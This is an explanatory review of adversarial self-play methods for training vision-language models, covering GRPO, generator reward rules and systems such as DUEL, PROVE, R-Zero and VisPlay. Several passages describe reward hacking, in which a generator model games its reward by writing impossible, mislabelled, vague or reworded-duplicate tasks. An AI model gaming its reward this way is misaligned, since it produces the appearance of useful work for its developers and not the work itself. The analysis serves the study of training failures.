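# Adversarial self-play for training vision-language models to reason: methods, stability and reward hacking

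## What are the parts of a self-play loop for models that read images?

Adversarial self-play trains AI models by having one model, the generator, set tasks for another, the solver. The generator is rewarded when the solver fails. Both start from the same model or from closely related ones. Since 2025 researchers have applied the method to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. The main attraction is lower cost, because the models produce their own training questions, often from unlabelled images, and people need to write few answers or none. Papers also call the generator the challenger, proposer, questioner or attacker, and the solver the reasoner or defender.

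### Vision-language models and checkable answers

A typical VLM, such as the openly released models described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector that maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, and a language model that reasons and writes the reply. In Qwen2.5-VL, the starting point for several self-play experiments, the vectors for patches of the image enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026), where a token is a word or a piece of one. The language model then writes its reply token by token, drawing on both the image and the text. Most developers train the encoder and the language model jointly, according to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026). Nothing in this design forces the reply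 to depend on the image, and a model can often guess a plausible answer from the question alone.

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A verifiable reward is a score from a mechanical check, in which a program compares the answer with a known correct one or runs a test on it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, credit such rewards with much of the recent progress in mathematical and programming ability. This method requires less human work than older training did, because the model writes its own reasoning and only the final answer needs checking. But people must still supply each question and its correct answer, which for a VLM means looking at a great many pictures. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, give the cost of this annotation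 as their reason for turning to self-play.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Most of the image systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only math problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

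Suppose a model answers a question about a chart four times. Each sampled answer, with its reasoning, is a rollout. Two are right and two are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread that is also 0.5 here, gives the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the update makes tokens in the correct rollouts more probable and tokens in the wrong ones less probable. To keep the steps small, the training objective caps how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability and penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

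With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the same arithmetic gives about +1.73 to the one correct rollout and −0.58 to each of the others, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. With 1, 1, 1, 1, every reward equals the average, so the differences are all 0 and the question has no effect on the model. Four failures also have no effect, even though the model plainly has something to learn from that question.

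*DAPO* (2025), a study of text mathematics, found that the share of questions the model always solves keeps rising during training. It samples extra questions and discards those the model solves every time or never, since all attempts at such a question earn the same reward. Adding this step to a recipe that already included several other fixes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. For images, *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, found identical rewards in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). Resampling eliminated these groups but took 1.87 times as many rollouts.

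The chance of a wasted group depends on how difficult the question is. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, eight rollouts all receive the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.9. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and a generator that keeps writing new questions might prevent this.

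### The loop

In the simplest version, the generator receives an unlabeled image and writes a task about it, such as a question or a claim to judge true or false. The solver receives the image and the task and produces a group of rollouts. Some procedure supplies the answer that counts as correct. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each rollout whose answer matches it and 0 for each of the others, and the generator's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. GRPO or a similar algorithm then updates both models, and in the next round the updated generator writes tasks for the updated solver.

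Systems differ in how many models they train and in what order. *RISE* (2026) uses one VLM in both roles. It trains the VLM first as the generator, then collects the questions and their answers and filters them (a filter of this kind is called a data gate), and then trains the solver. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a system for video, also uses a single set of weights and changes only the prompt. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate models that start from the same VLM: a generator, a coder that turns the generator's plan into a 3D scene, and a solver. Each round trains the generator for 5 steps, then the coder for 5 and the solver for 15, with the other two models frozen each time.

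The coder is needed because a self-play loop for VLMs requires images as well as questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) points out this difficulty, which text systems don't face. Most loops use existing images, but a few, including these two, generate programs that render new ones.

### Who decides what is correct

Self-play first became known through games. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM played 1.5 million games against itself and came close to the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's programs reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games. The rules of both games determine the winner however badly the two sides play, so even a match between beginners produces a correct result to learn from. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applied a similar contest to images. One network produces images and a second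 learns to tell them from real photographs. The correct answer is also available automatically here, since the training program records where each image came from. Self-play was later applied to language models. SPIN, a 2024 method, set a model against its own previous version, but it still relied on human-written reference answers.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model through self-play and uses the Python interpreter to check its answers. One model acts as both generator and solver. As generator, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs them. Programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs are discarded; for the rest, Python records the output. As solver, the model must predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from examples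 of its inputs and outputs. Python checks each answer, and when the task is to find an input, it accepts any input that yields the right output. The process can start from a single seed program that returns its input.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this training raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1 and the average on three programming benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6. The combined score beat the best comparable model trained on human-curated questions by 1.8 points. Among coding models, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares rewards within each combination of role and task type instead of within each question. All of this evidence comes from text and code, so it is an inference that the recipe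 should also work on photographs, and the weak point of that inference is the recipe's reliance on an interpreter.

No interpreter can check the answer to an open question about a photograph. A program that counted the people waiting for the bus in a street scene, for example, would itself have to be a vision model. If the generator and the solver both mistake a lamp-post for a person, the loop produces a wrong label and then rewards the solver for repeating the mistake. Copies of one VLM seem especially likely to share such mistakes because they start with the same vision encoder. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes correlated errors of this kind as a general hazard wherever the models that produce and evaluate answers share weights.

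The image systems differ mainly in what replaces the interpreter. VisPlay and EvoLMM (2025) sample several answers from the solver and use the most common one as the standard. A model's answer that training treats as correct is called a pseudo-label, and a reward for agreeing with one's own other samples is a self-consistency reward. Vision-Zero (2025) takes its rewards from a game over an original picture and an edited copy, according to *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026). DUEL (May 2026) tells the generator to write one true claim and one false claim, and uses those instructions as the labels. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) has a model convert each image into a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart, from which fixed programs compute a question and its answer. Tempo-Zero (October 2026) and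 Spatial-Zero (November 2026) are the closest to using an interpreter, because their programs create the video or scene and the correct answer follows from the program's own record of events or geometry. The drawback is that the models train on artificial images. This may matter little, since Tempo-Zero trained only on rendered video and still improved on average across twelve benchmarks of real video.

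Heakl and colleagues use an image containing one mug to show how a wrong label harms GRPO training. Three of five rollouts answer "2", so 2 becomes the pseudo-label. Each of those three receives an advantage of about +0.82 and each of the other two receives −1.22, which pushes the model away from the right answer. When human raters checked 500 generated questions, they found that 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of labels from a model acting as judge.

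Chen and colleagues rank the possible referees, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by program execution, learned judges, and a model's agreement with itself. They observe that self-improvement is stronger where the referee ranks higher, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Li and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with answers computed from the geometry and once with answers from a model. Both runs used the same checks on scenes and questions. The model's average over six spatial reasoning benchmarks was 47.78 before training, 50.53 after training with computed answers, and 47.56 after training with model-made ones. Changing only the source of the answers therefore removed the method's entire gain, even though 86.7% of the model-made answers were right. The 0.22-point drop below the untrained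 model is too small to count as harm, and the result covers one model on one family of tasks.

### What the generator earns

The solver is usually rewarded for matching the label. One option for the generator is a reward of 1 − p, where p is the share of rollouts that solve the task, so its reward rises as the solver fails more often. This makes the game close to zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. DUEL follows this principle and adds a bonus for keeping the false claim close in wording to the true one.

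Other systems give the highest reward for tasks of medium difficulty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for R-Zero, a text system, as 1 − 2|p − ½| minus a penalty for repeated questions. VisPlay applies the same idea to images, and Spatial-Zero uses 4p(1 − p). Such a generator acts as an adversary only until the solver fails half the time, because making a task harder raises its reward up to that point and lowers it afterwards. The table shows the reward under each rule, excluding bonuses and penalties, by how many of eight rollouts solve the task.

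| Rule | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain payment for failure | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |

The rule used by Zhao and colleagues gives a task a higher reward the more often the solver fails it, with a safeguard against impossible tasks. The highest reward therefore goes to tasks that the solver barely manages, although they describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty.

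One question from Spatial-Zero shows how the difficulty reward favors questions of middling difficulty. The solver had to name the object on top of a television. At first the other objects were well away from the television, and the solver answered correctly in seven of eight rollouts. Over two more rounds, the generator put a lantern behind and above the television and a spray can against its side. Accuracy fell to six of eight and then four of eight, while the difficulty reward rose from 0.44 to 0.75 and then 1.

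The generator can exploit each reward rule. If it is rewarded whenever the solver fails, it gets the maximum reward for a question that nobody could answer or one with a wrong label, and the solver learns nothing because all its attempts score zero. Rewarding questions of middling difficulty prevents this, but a vague question can also split the solver's answers evenly and so get as much reward as a hard one. If the label comes from a majority vote, this rule steers the generator towards the questions on which, as Heakl and colleagues note, the vote is least reliable.

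## How does writing false claims train a model to check them?

DUEL, which Qiu and colleagues built at Meta AI, tells a generator to write one true claim and one false claim about an image. The solver should answer "yes" to the claim written as true and "no" to the one written as false, so the labels come from the instructions and the images need no captions.

The false claim should be a hard negative, meaning one that differs only slightly from a true claim. A solver can reject "This chart shows the population of Mars" without looking at the chart. But it has to look to tell whether "The red bar is taller than the blue bar" or "The red bar is shorter than the blue bar" is true, because the two are about equally plausible as text. Qiu and colleagues expect practice on such pairs to make the solver rely more on the image in general, including when it answers ordinary questions.

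### One training step

DUEL trains the generator and the solver as separate models. It freezes the vision encoder and uses LoRA, which trains small sets of weights added to the language model. Training can therefore change how each model uses the information the encoder extracts from a picture, but not what information is extracted.

Each step begins with one unlabeled image. The generator writes a true claim about it and explains the visual evidence. It then receives the image again with this claim and writes a false version. The solver judges the two claims separately, so it cannot spot the false one by comparing them. It writes three replies to each claim, each describing the evidence before answering "yes" or "no".

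A program scores the six replies and groups them into three pairs, each with one reply about the true claim and one about the false claim. It adds the two scores in each pair and applies GRPO to the three totals. Both replies in a pair therefore get the same advantage, so training can make a correct reply less likely because the other reply in its pair was wrong.

The generator learns from the average of the three totals. It updates every second step in the training settings, but every step in the printed algorithm. A full run is 5,000 steps, which takes about 24 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors for a 7-billion-parameter model.

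Nothing in this loop checks the labels. If the generator misreads a chart and labels a false claim as true, a solver that reads the chart correctly loses reward and the generator gains reward.

### The bonus for small changes

To keep the false claim close to the true one, DUEL pays the generator for similarity. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one claim into the other, then divides by the length of the longer claim:

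d = edits ÷ length of the longer claim

The similarity bonus is e^(−αd), where d is the distance between the claims and α sets how steeply the bonus falls as d increases. Qiu and colleagues set α to 5 and multiply the bonus by 0.2 before adding it to the generator's reward.

"The red bar is taller than the blue bar" has nine words. Changing "taller" to "shorter" is one substitution, so if each word counts as one token, d = 1/9, or about 0.11. The bonus is e^(−5/9), about 0.57, and adds about 0.11 to the reward. The generator could instead make the claim false by swapping the colors to get "The blue bar is taller than the red bar." That takes two substitutions, which lowers the bonus to 0.33 and its contribution to 0.07. A false claim that shares no words with the true one would add only 0.001.

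The formula measures only wording, not meaning. Replacing "taller" with "higher" keeps the claim true but earns the same bonus as replacing it with "shorter". An exact copy of the true claim would earn the maximum bonus of 0.2.

### What a confident answer earns

The solver's reward multiplies two numbers. One is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong verdict. The other is the mean surprisal of the reply, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Tokens that the model was sure of have a surprisal near 0, and unlikely tokens have a high one. With ℓ for the mean log-probability of the reply's tokens, the formula is:

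solver's reward = (+1 or −1) × (−ℓ)

Suppose a confident reply has a mean log-probability of −0.2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 82%, and a hesitant reply has one of −1.0, or 37%. If both are correct, the confident reply gets a reward of 0.2 and the hesitant one gets 1.0. If both are wrong, they get −0.2 and −1.0. The formula that Qiu and colleagues print therefore gives confident replies a smaller reward when they are correct and a smaller penalty when they are wrong, which contradicts the claim in their main text that this reward "promotes consistently confident correctness while penalizing confident errors".

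GRPO then preserves this ordering in the update. The table shows three pairs of replies to one pair of claims, using the same two confidence levels. The last column shows what the advantages would be if only the verdicts counted, each scoring +1 or −1.

| Replies to the true and the false claim | Scores | Total | Advantage | Advantage from verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right and confident | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.98 | +0.71 |
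| First right but hesitant, second wrong but confident | 1.0 and −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.39 | −1.41 |
| Both right but hesitant | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.37 | +0.71 |

The pair with two confident, correct replies receives the lowest advantage, below a pair that contains an error, and the update makes the correct pair less probable.

Surprisal is also a poor measure of how sure the solver is of its verdict, because it is averaged over the whole reply, and most of the reply describes the evidence. In a reply of 40 tokens, lowering the probability of the final "yes" from 99% to 50% raises the mean surprisal by only about 0.02. Unusual wording in the description could easily raise it more.

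The generator's reward is the negative of the solver's average total, plus the weighted similarity bonus:

generator's reward = −(average total) + 0.2 × e^(−5d)

The replies in the table have an average total of 1.07, so with the one-word change from "taller" to "shorter" the generator's reward is −1.07 + 0.11, or about −0.95. The generator writes only one pair of claims per step, so there is no group to compare this reward with, and the raw reward scales the update. The update makes the claims less probable when the reward is negative, as it is here, and more probable when it is positive.

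The odd treatment of confidence also affects the generator. Its reward is −0.29 when every reply is right and confident, and falls to −1.89 when every reply is right but hesitant. As printed, then, the formula discourages claims that the solver finds difficult but judges correctly, which a training curriculum would normally favor.

### The case for rewarding hesitation

Qiu and colleagues have a good reason to base the reward on more than the verdict, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every reply to a claim gets the same reward. With only three replies per claim, a solver that is right 90% of the time gives three identical verdicts 73% of the time. Surprisal almost always differs between replies, so including it restores the signal.

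But the signal also has to improve the solver's answers. Suppose the solver gets both claims wrong in all three attempts, with surprisals of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on each claim. The total rewards are −0.4, −1.2 and −2.0, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update makes the most confident error more likely, whereas a reward for verdicts alone would have left the model unchanged.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues concede that correct answers get a higher reward when the model is less confident. They defend this as a way of mining hard examples, because it gives more weight to uncertain but correct reasoning. They do not discuss the corresponding effect on wrong answers. The defence is weak even for correct answers. GRPO compares three replies to the same pair of claims, so a difference in surprisal between them can't mean that one example was harder than another.

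A milder version of the idea has better support. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a text model to write mathematical proofs and found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely. They therefore reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to about a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs that were more probable relative to the model's other attempts. With this change, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 8,008 under the same settings without it. The untrained model solved 7,707.

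Their version has safeguards that DUEL's printed reward lacks. Incorrect proofs always earn zero, and training skips groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. The discount for proofs is small, whereas one correct answer in DUEL can earn five times as much as another, as in the example above. A proof assistant checks every proof. The benefit appeared mainly when the model could make many attempts at a problem, and He and colleagues saw a slight loss with one or two attempts. A wider range of proofs is useful because any valid one will do, but a solver choosing between "yes" and "no" has much less to gain from variety.

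Other work on text models supports the opposite treatment of errors from DUEL's formula. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO training on mathematics made a substantial share of wrong answers more probable than they had been in the original model. Their method increases the penalty on those answers. With its strength set to 1, an error whose log-probability has risen by 2 gets about 3.1 times the usual penalty, while one whose log-probability has fallen by 3 gets 1.05 times. The method improved performance across three model families, particularly when the models had many attempts. Its measure compares the current model with the original, whereas DUEL's surprisal depends only on the current model.

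*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) deals with the case in which every attempt is wrong. Much like DUEL, it averages log-probability over length, but it gives the more confident errors a larger penalty. It treats this penalty as a weak, auxiliary signal because differences in confidence can't replace a checked answer.

A reward can also depend directly on the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a text model stated its confidence, q, after each answer. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the two rewards were 0.99 and −0.81. At 0.5, they were 0.75 and −0.25. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong, which is the pattern DUEL's main text describes.

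On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for a model trained with this reward and 0.37 for one trained on correctness alone. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. Damani and colleagues also proved that the reward is highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states its true chance of being right. None of these experiments used images, so we can only infer that the same corrections would help a VLM judge claims.

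### Signs of a different formula

The printed formula may not be the one that produced DUEL's results. In their appendix on training settings, Qiu and colleagues describe runs in which the solver rejects more and more claims until its reward on true claims collapses. They explain that as the probability of accepting a true claim falls, e^ℓ approaches 0 and the reward disappears. Under the printed formula, however, the reward for a correct but improbable "yes" would rise as its probability fell.

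A reward of e^ℓ would match the main text for correct answers. A confident reply would receive 0.82 and a hesitant one 0.37, which reverses their order under the printed formula. The appendix also describes a high reward on false claims as a bad sign, but under the printed formula the solver gets that reward by correctly rejecting the claims, so it would be a good sign.

Other terms in the appendix, including a "majority-vote reward mechanism" and a "soft gamma", resemble an earlier system, *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025). Its solver earns p^γ, where p is the share of sampled answers that agree with the one being scored and γ is 0.7. DUEL took its image setup from EvoLMM, so it may also have reused some of the reward code.

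Qiu and colleagues add that their main results came from runs without the reward floor they later introduced to prevent the collapse. This suggests that the main runs used the reward in the appendix, but the paper does not confirm this. The benchmark results are evidence about the system they trained, but they can't be counted as support for the printed formula, because that system may not have used it.

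### Benchmark gains

Qiu and colleagues tested the trained solvers on eight benchmarks covering mathematics in pictures (MathVerse, MathVista and VisNumBench), charts and diagrams (ChartQA and AI2D), and general or scientific questions (ScienceQA, MMMU and MuirBench). The average score of the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 64.6 to 66.0. Three other models improved by similar amounts with the same settings.

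| Model | Average before | Average after | Smallest gain on one benchmark | Largest gain on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.8 | 55.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8 | 63.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma3-12B-IT | 55.0 | 56.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Scores improved for all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains are small, but chance variation in the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, the standard deviation on each benchmark was between 0.18 and 0.46 points over five random samplings. These samplings seem to be repeated tests of one trained model, in which case the standard deviation doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

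One published example asks for the median value of the line for Japan between 2013 and 2015. The original model answered 33, and the trained one correctly answered 35. The generator also improved, from 64.6 to 65.2 on average, although it was trained only to write claims. The solver did better than the generator on every benchmark, which fits the idea that judging claims is more useful training than writing them. Some of the training images came from the same sources as the tests, which makes these gains harder to interpret.

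It is less clear that DUEL beats earlier methods. Its results table puts EvoLMM at 65.5, half a point behind DUEL. On the six benchmarks that both teams used, the table implies average gains of 0.9 points for EvoLMM and 1.4 for DUEL. But Thawakar and colleagues reported an average gain of 1.5 points for EvoLMM on those six, using the same base model. The two teams measured slightly different starting scores, such as 83.4 and 84.0 on ChartQA. DUEL is either ahead of EvoLMM or about level with it, depending on which team's figures one uses.

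DUEL took about 48 processor-hours, against roughly 160 for Vision-Zero, the system based on a game over edited pictures. Qiu and colleagues call this a threefold saving, but they also estimate that their processors were about twice as fast. Adjusted for that difference in speed, Vision-Zero used about 1.7 times as much compute as DUEL.

### Which parts matter

Qiu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one part of the method removed at a time. One version removes pairing, so the generator writes the false claim without seeing the true one. Another removes the similarity bonus, and a third bases the solver's reward only on whether the verdict is right.

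| Version | ChartQA | AI2D | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4 | 82.6 | 64.6 |
| DUEL without pairing | 82.7 | 82.7 | 64.6 |
| DUEL without the similarity bonus | 84.6 | 82.6 | 65.1 |
| DUEL with rewards for verdicts only | 85.1 | 83.4 | 65.4 |
| Full DUEL | 85.5 | 84.2 | 66.0 |

Removing the pairing lowers the ChartQA score by 2.8 points, to below the original model's, and eliminates the average gain across all eight benchmarks. Self-play on true and false claims therefore improved the average only when the false claim was a variation on the true one. This fits the argument that unrelated false claims are too easy to reject from the text, although the experiment did not measure how much either solver used the image.

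The bonus makes a smaller difference, probably because asking for a variation on the true claim already keeps most false claims close to it. In the paper's sensitivity tests, accuracy was highest with a bonus weight of about 0.2 to 0.3. A higher weight leaves the generator less room to find difficult edits.

The disputed reward contributes the least, about 0.6 points on average, though removing it lowered the score on every benchmark. With a plain reward for correct verdicts, DUEL keeps more than half of its gain. The uncertainty about the formula therefore affects a minor part of the result, but it also affects one of the paper's main claims to novelty. Qiu and colleagues report no measure of variation for these versions, so the smaller differences are less certain than the effect of pairing.

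Increasing the collection from 1,000 to 12,000 images made almost no difference. The average on six of the benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 69.0 with 1,000 images and to 69.3 with 12,000. This may be because the generator can write many different claims about each image, so it keeps producing new tasks from a small collection. Training may also have been too short to use all the images. If each step uses one image, as in the printed algorithm, a run of 5,000 steps covers less than half of the 12,000, though the settings also accumulate updates over four examples, which might allow it to cover more. These runs do not exactly match the main results. With 6,000 images, the score on AI2D is 85.6 here and 84.2 in the main table.

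### Starting from a true caption

DUEL depends on the generator to get both claims right. *ViCrit* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, starting with descriptions already known to be true and adding errors afterwards. It uses 384,000 images with human-written captions averaging 196 words. A language model inserts one error into each caption, such as a different object or a reversed relation, and the VLM must find the altered words. Guessing rarely finds them, whereas guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time. However, people must write the captions, which is the kind of work self-play is supposed to avoid. The errors also do not adapt to the model's weaknesses as it learns.

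*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) combines true captions with self-play. Its system, PROVE, uses one VLM in three roles. The mutator chooses a phrase in a correct caption and a replacement that changes an object, attribute, count or relation. A program makes the edit, rejecting it if the phrase is missing or appears more than once. The verifier judges the altered caption and explains what is wrong. The repairer uses that explanation to rewrite the caption, and the verifier then judges the result.

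The mutator earns reward when the verifier accepts the altered caption or rejects the repaired one, with a deduction for wide edits. The repairer earns reward when the verifier accepts its caption and when the verdict changes between the two rounds, with a deduction for needless rewriting. The verifier earns no direct reward for its replies. It improves because all three roles share the same weights, so training the model to alter and repair captions also changes how it judges them.

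Training on 48,000 captioned images raised Qwen3.5-2B's average score from 83.22 to 86.85 across four groups of tests for mismatched objects, attributes and relations. The largest gain, 7.25 points, was on ARO, which tests whether a model can tell which attribute belongs to which object and how objects relate. Starting from a true caption removes one of DUEL's two sources of wrong labels. The remaining source is edits that leave the caption true, such as changing "sofa" to "couch".

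These tests closely resemble the training task. Huang and colleagues found only limited changes on broader benchmarks, and the changes varied by benchmark. DUEL was tested mostly on broader benchmarks, so comparing its gain of 1.4 points with PROVE's gain of 3.6 does not show which method teaches a model more.

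## How does a question-writing generator find the right difficulty?

DUEL's generator writes claims to judge true or false. Many other systems let the generator write its own questions, which gives it more ways to make the solver fail. For example, no solver can answer "What is the driver's middle name?" from a photograph of a taxi. If the generator is rewarded only when the solver fails, training gives it no incentive to write better questions than this.

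*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) described this problem in simulated mazes, where one program placed the walls and an agent had to reach a goal. A program rewarded when the agent failed had an incentive to wall off the goal completely. Placing the walls at random made the task too easy, because the result rarely resembled a maze. To avoid both extremes, a generator needs a reward that is lower for impossible tasks as well as for easy ones.

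### Rewards that fall at both ends

Suppose a solver is right with probability p and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is p. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the solver's success rate p is 0.5. GRPO's training signal comes from differences between rollouts, so variance is a natural measure of how much the solver can learn from a question.

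*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal argument from earlier work. The KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one measures how differently the two spread probability over possible answers. It is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solver's success rate on a question and β is a setting that controls how much randomness training preserves. This minimum is largest when p is one half, so a question that the solver gets right half the time guarantees the most room for improvement. The actual room can be larger than the minimum, however. At p = 0 the minimum is 0, but a solver that always fails an answerable question may still have a great deal to learn from it.

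There is also a stronger case for avoiding questions that are very easy or very hard than for aiming at a success rate of exactly one half. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average size of an advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the solver's success rate. This is 1 at p = 0.5 and still 0.87 at p = 0.25.

Dennis and colleagues used a different fix, based on regret, which is the difference between the best reward an agent could have got and the reward it did get. Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret by adding a second solver. Both solvers attempt the same maze several times, and the generator's reward is the second solver's best result minus the first solver's average. An impossible maze gives the generator no reward because both solvers fail. The reward is highest for mazes that the second solver can solve and the first cannot.

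The table compares these rewards for tasks that a solver either passes or fails. The last row assumes that the second solver is as able as the first and makes four attempts, so the expected regret is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p.

| Generator's reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for failure, 1 − p | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Peak at one half, 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
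| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Regret, second solver succeeds | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Regret, second solver always fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Regret, equally able solvers | 0 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0 |

When the second solver succeeds, regret equals a simple reward for the first solver's failure, so it is highest for the hardest task that a solver can still solve. A reward that peaks at a 50% success rate gives nothing for a solvable task that the first solver always fails. When the two solvers are equally able, however, regret is also highest for tasks of medium difficulty.

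Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained with PAIRED coped better with unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random or purely hostile ones. They also proved that minimizing the worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and success is worth clearly more than failure. However, the simulator could always detect whether an agent had reached the goal, whereas for a question about a photograph, a person or another system must judge which solver is right.

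### R-Zero

R-Zero is a text-only system that trains on mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare. Two copies of one base model serve as generator and solver, and they take turns training.

The generator trains first, for five steps, while the solver stays fixed. It is prompted to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The generator's uncertainty reward depends on p̂, the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, and is highest when p̂ is one half. Huang and colleagues call p̂ the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures how consistent the solver's answers are.

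With this reward alone, the generator could write one good problem over and over. R-Zero therefore groups the problems in each batch by BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward. If a quarter of the batch is near-copies of one problem, the reward for each copy drops by 0.25. Because BLEU compares only wording, the generator could still reuse the same idea in different words.

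The generator then stays fixed and writes 8,000 problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and a data gate keeps the problems on which three to seven answers match the pseudo-label. The solver trains on these for 15 steps before the next round begins.

Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 (49.9 in the main results table). Training the same model on human-labeled math problems gave 49.0. The three rounds also raised its average on three broader reasoning benchmarks from 26.3 to 31.2.

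Some of the improvement does not depend on training the generator. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on problems from an untrained generator. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 45.0, achieving about a third of the full gain in the main table. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 52.1 this way and to 53.7 with the full method, so about two-thirds of its gain did not require a trained generator.

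Removing either the repetition penalty or the data gate lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores. It scored 45.8 in mathematics without the penalty and 47.4 without the gate. Removing the gate also left its score on the broader benchmarks at 26.7, close to its starting score.

### VisPlay

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues) applies the same design to images. Its generator writes questions about unlabeled images, and the data gate keeps a question if 25% to 75% of the answers to it agree.

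According to the supplement to *VisPlay*, the generator writes eight candidate questions per image, which can be yes-or-no, multiple-choice with four options, or numerical. The repetition penalty compares only questions about the same image. If the penalty has the same weight as in R-Zero, eight versions of one question about an image all receive a reward of 0, but the generator can ask the same question about every image without being penalized. The 47,000 training images include charts, medical scans, textbook pictures and driving scenes. In each round, the generator and the solver each train for 20 steps in the 3-billion-parameter model and 10 steps in the larger ones.

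He and colleagues report that three rounds raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on seven benchmarks from 30.6 to 47.3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 40.4 to 48.6. Several of their printed averages do not match the scores in the same rows, so the table here gives averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model | Before training | Questions from an untrained generator | VisPlay, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
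| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 49.9 |
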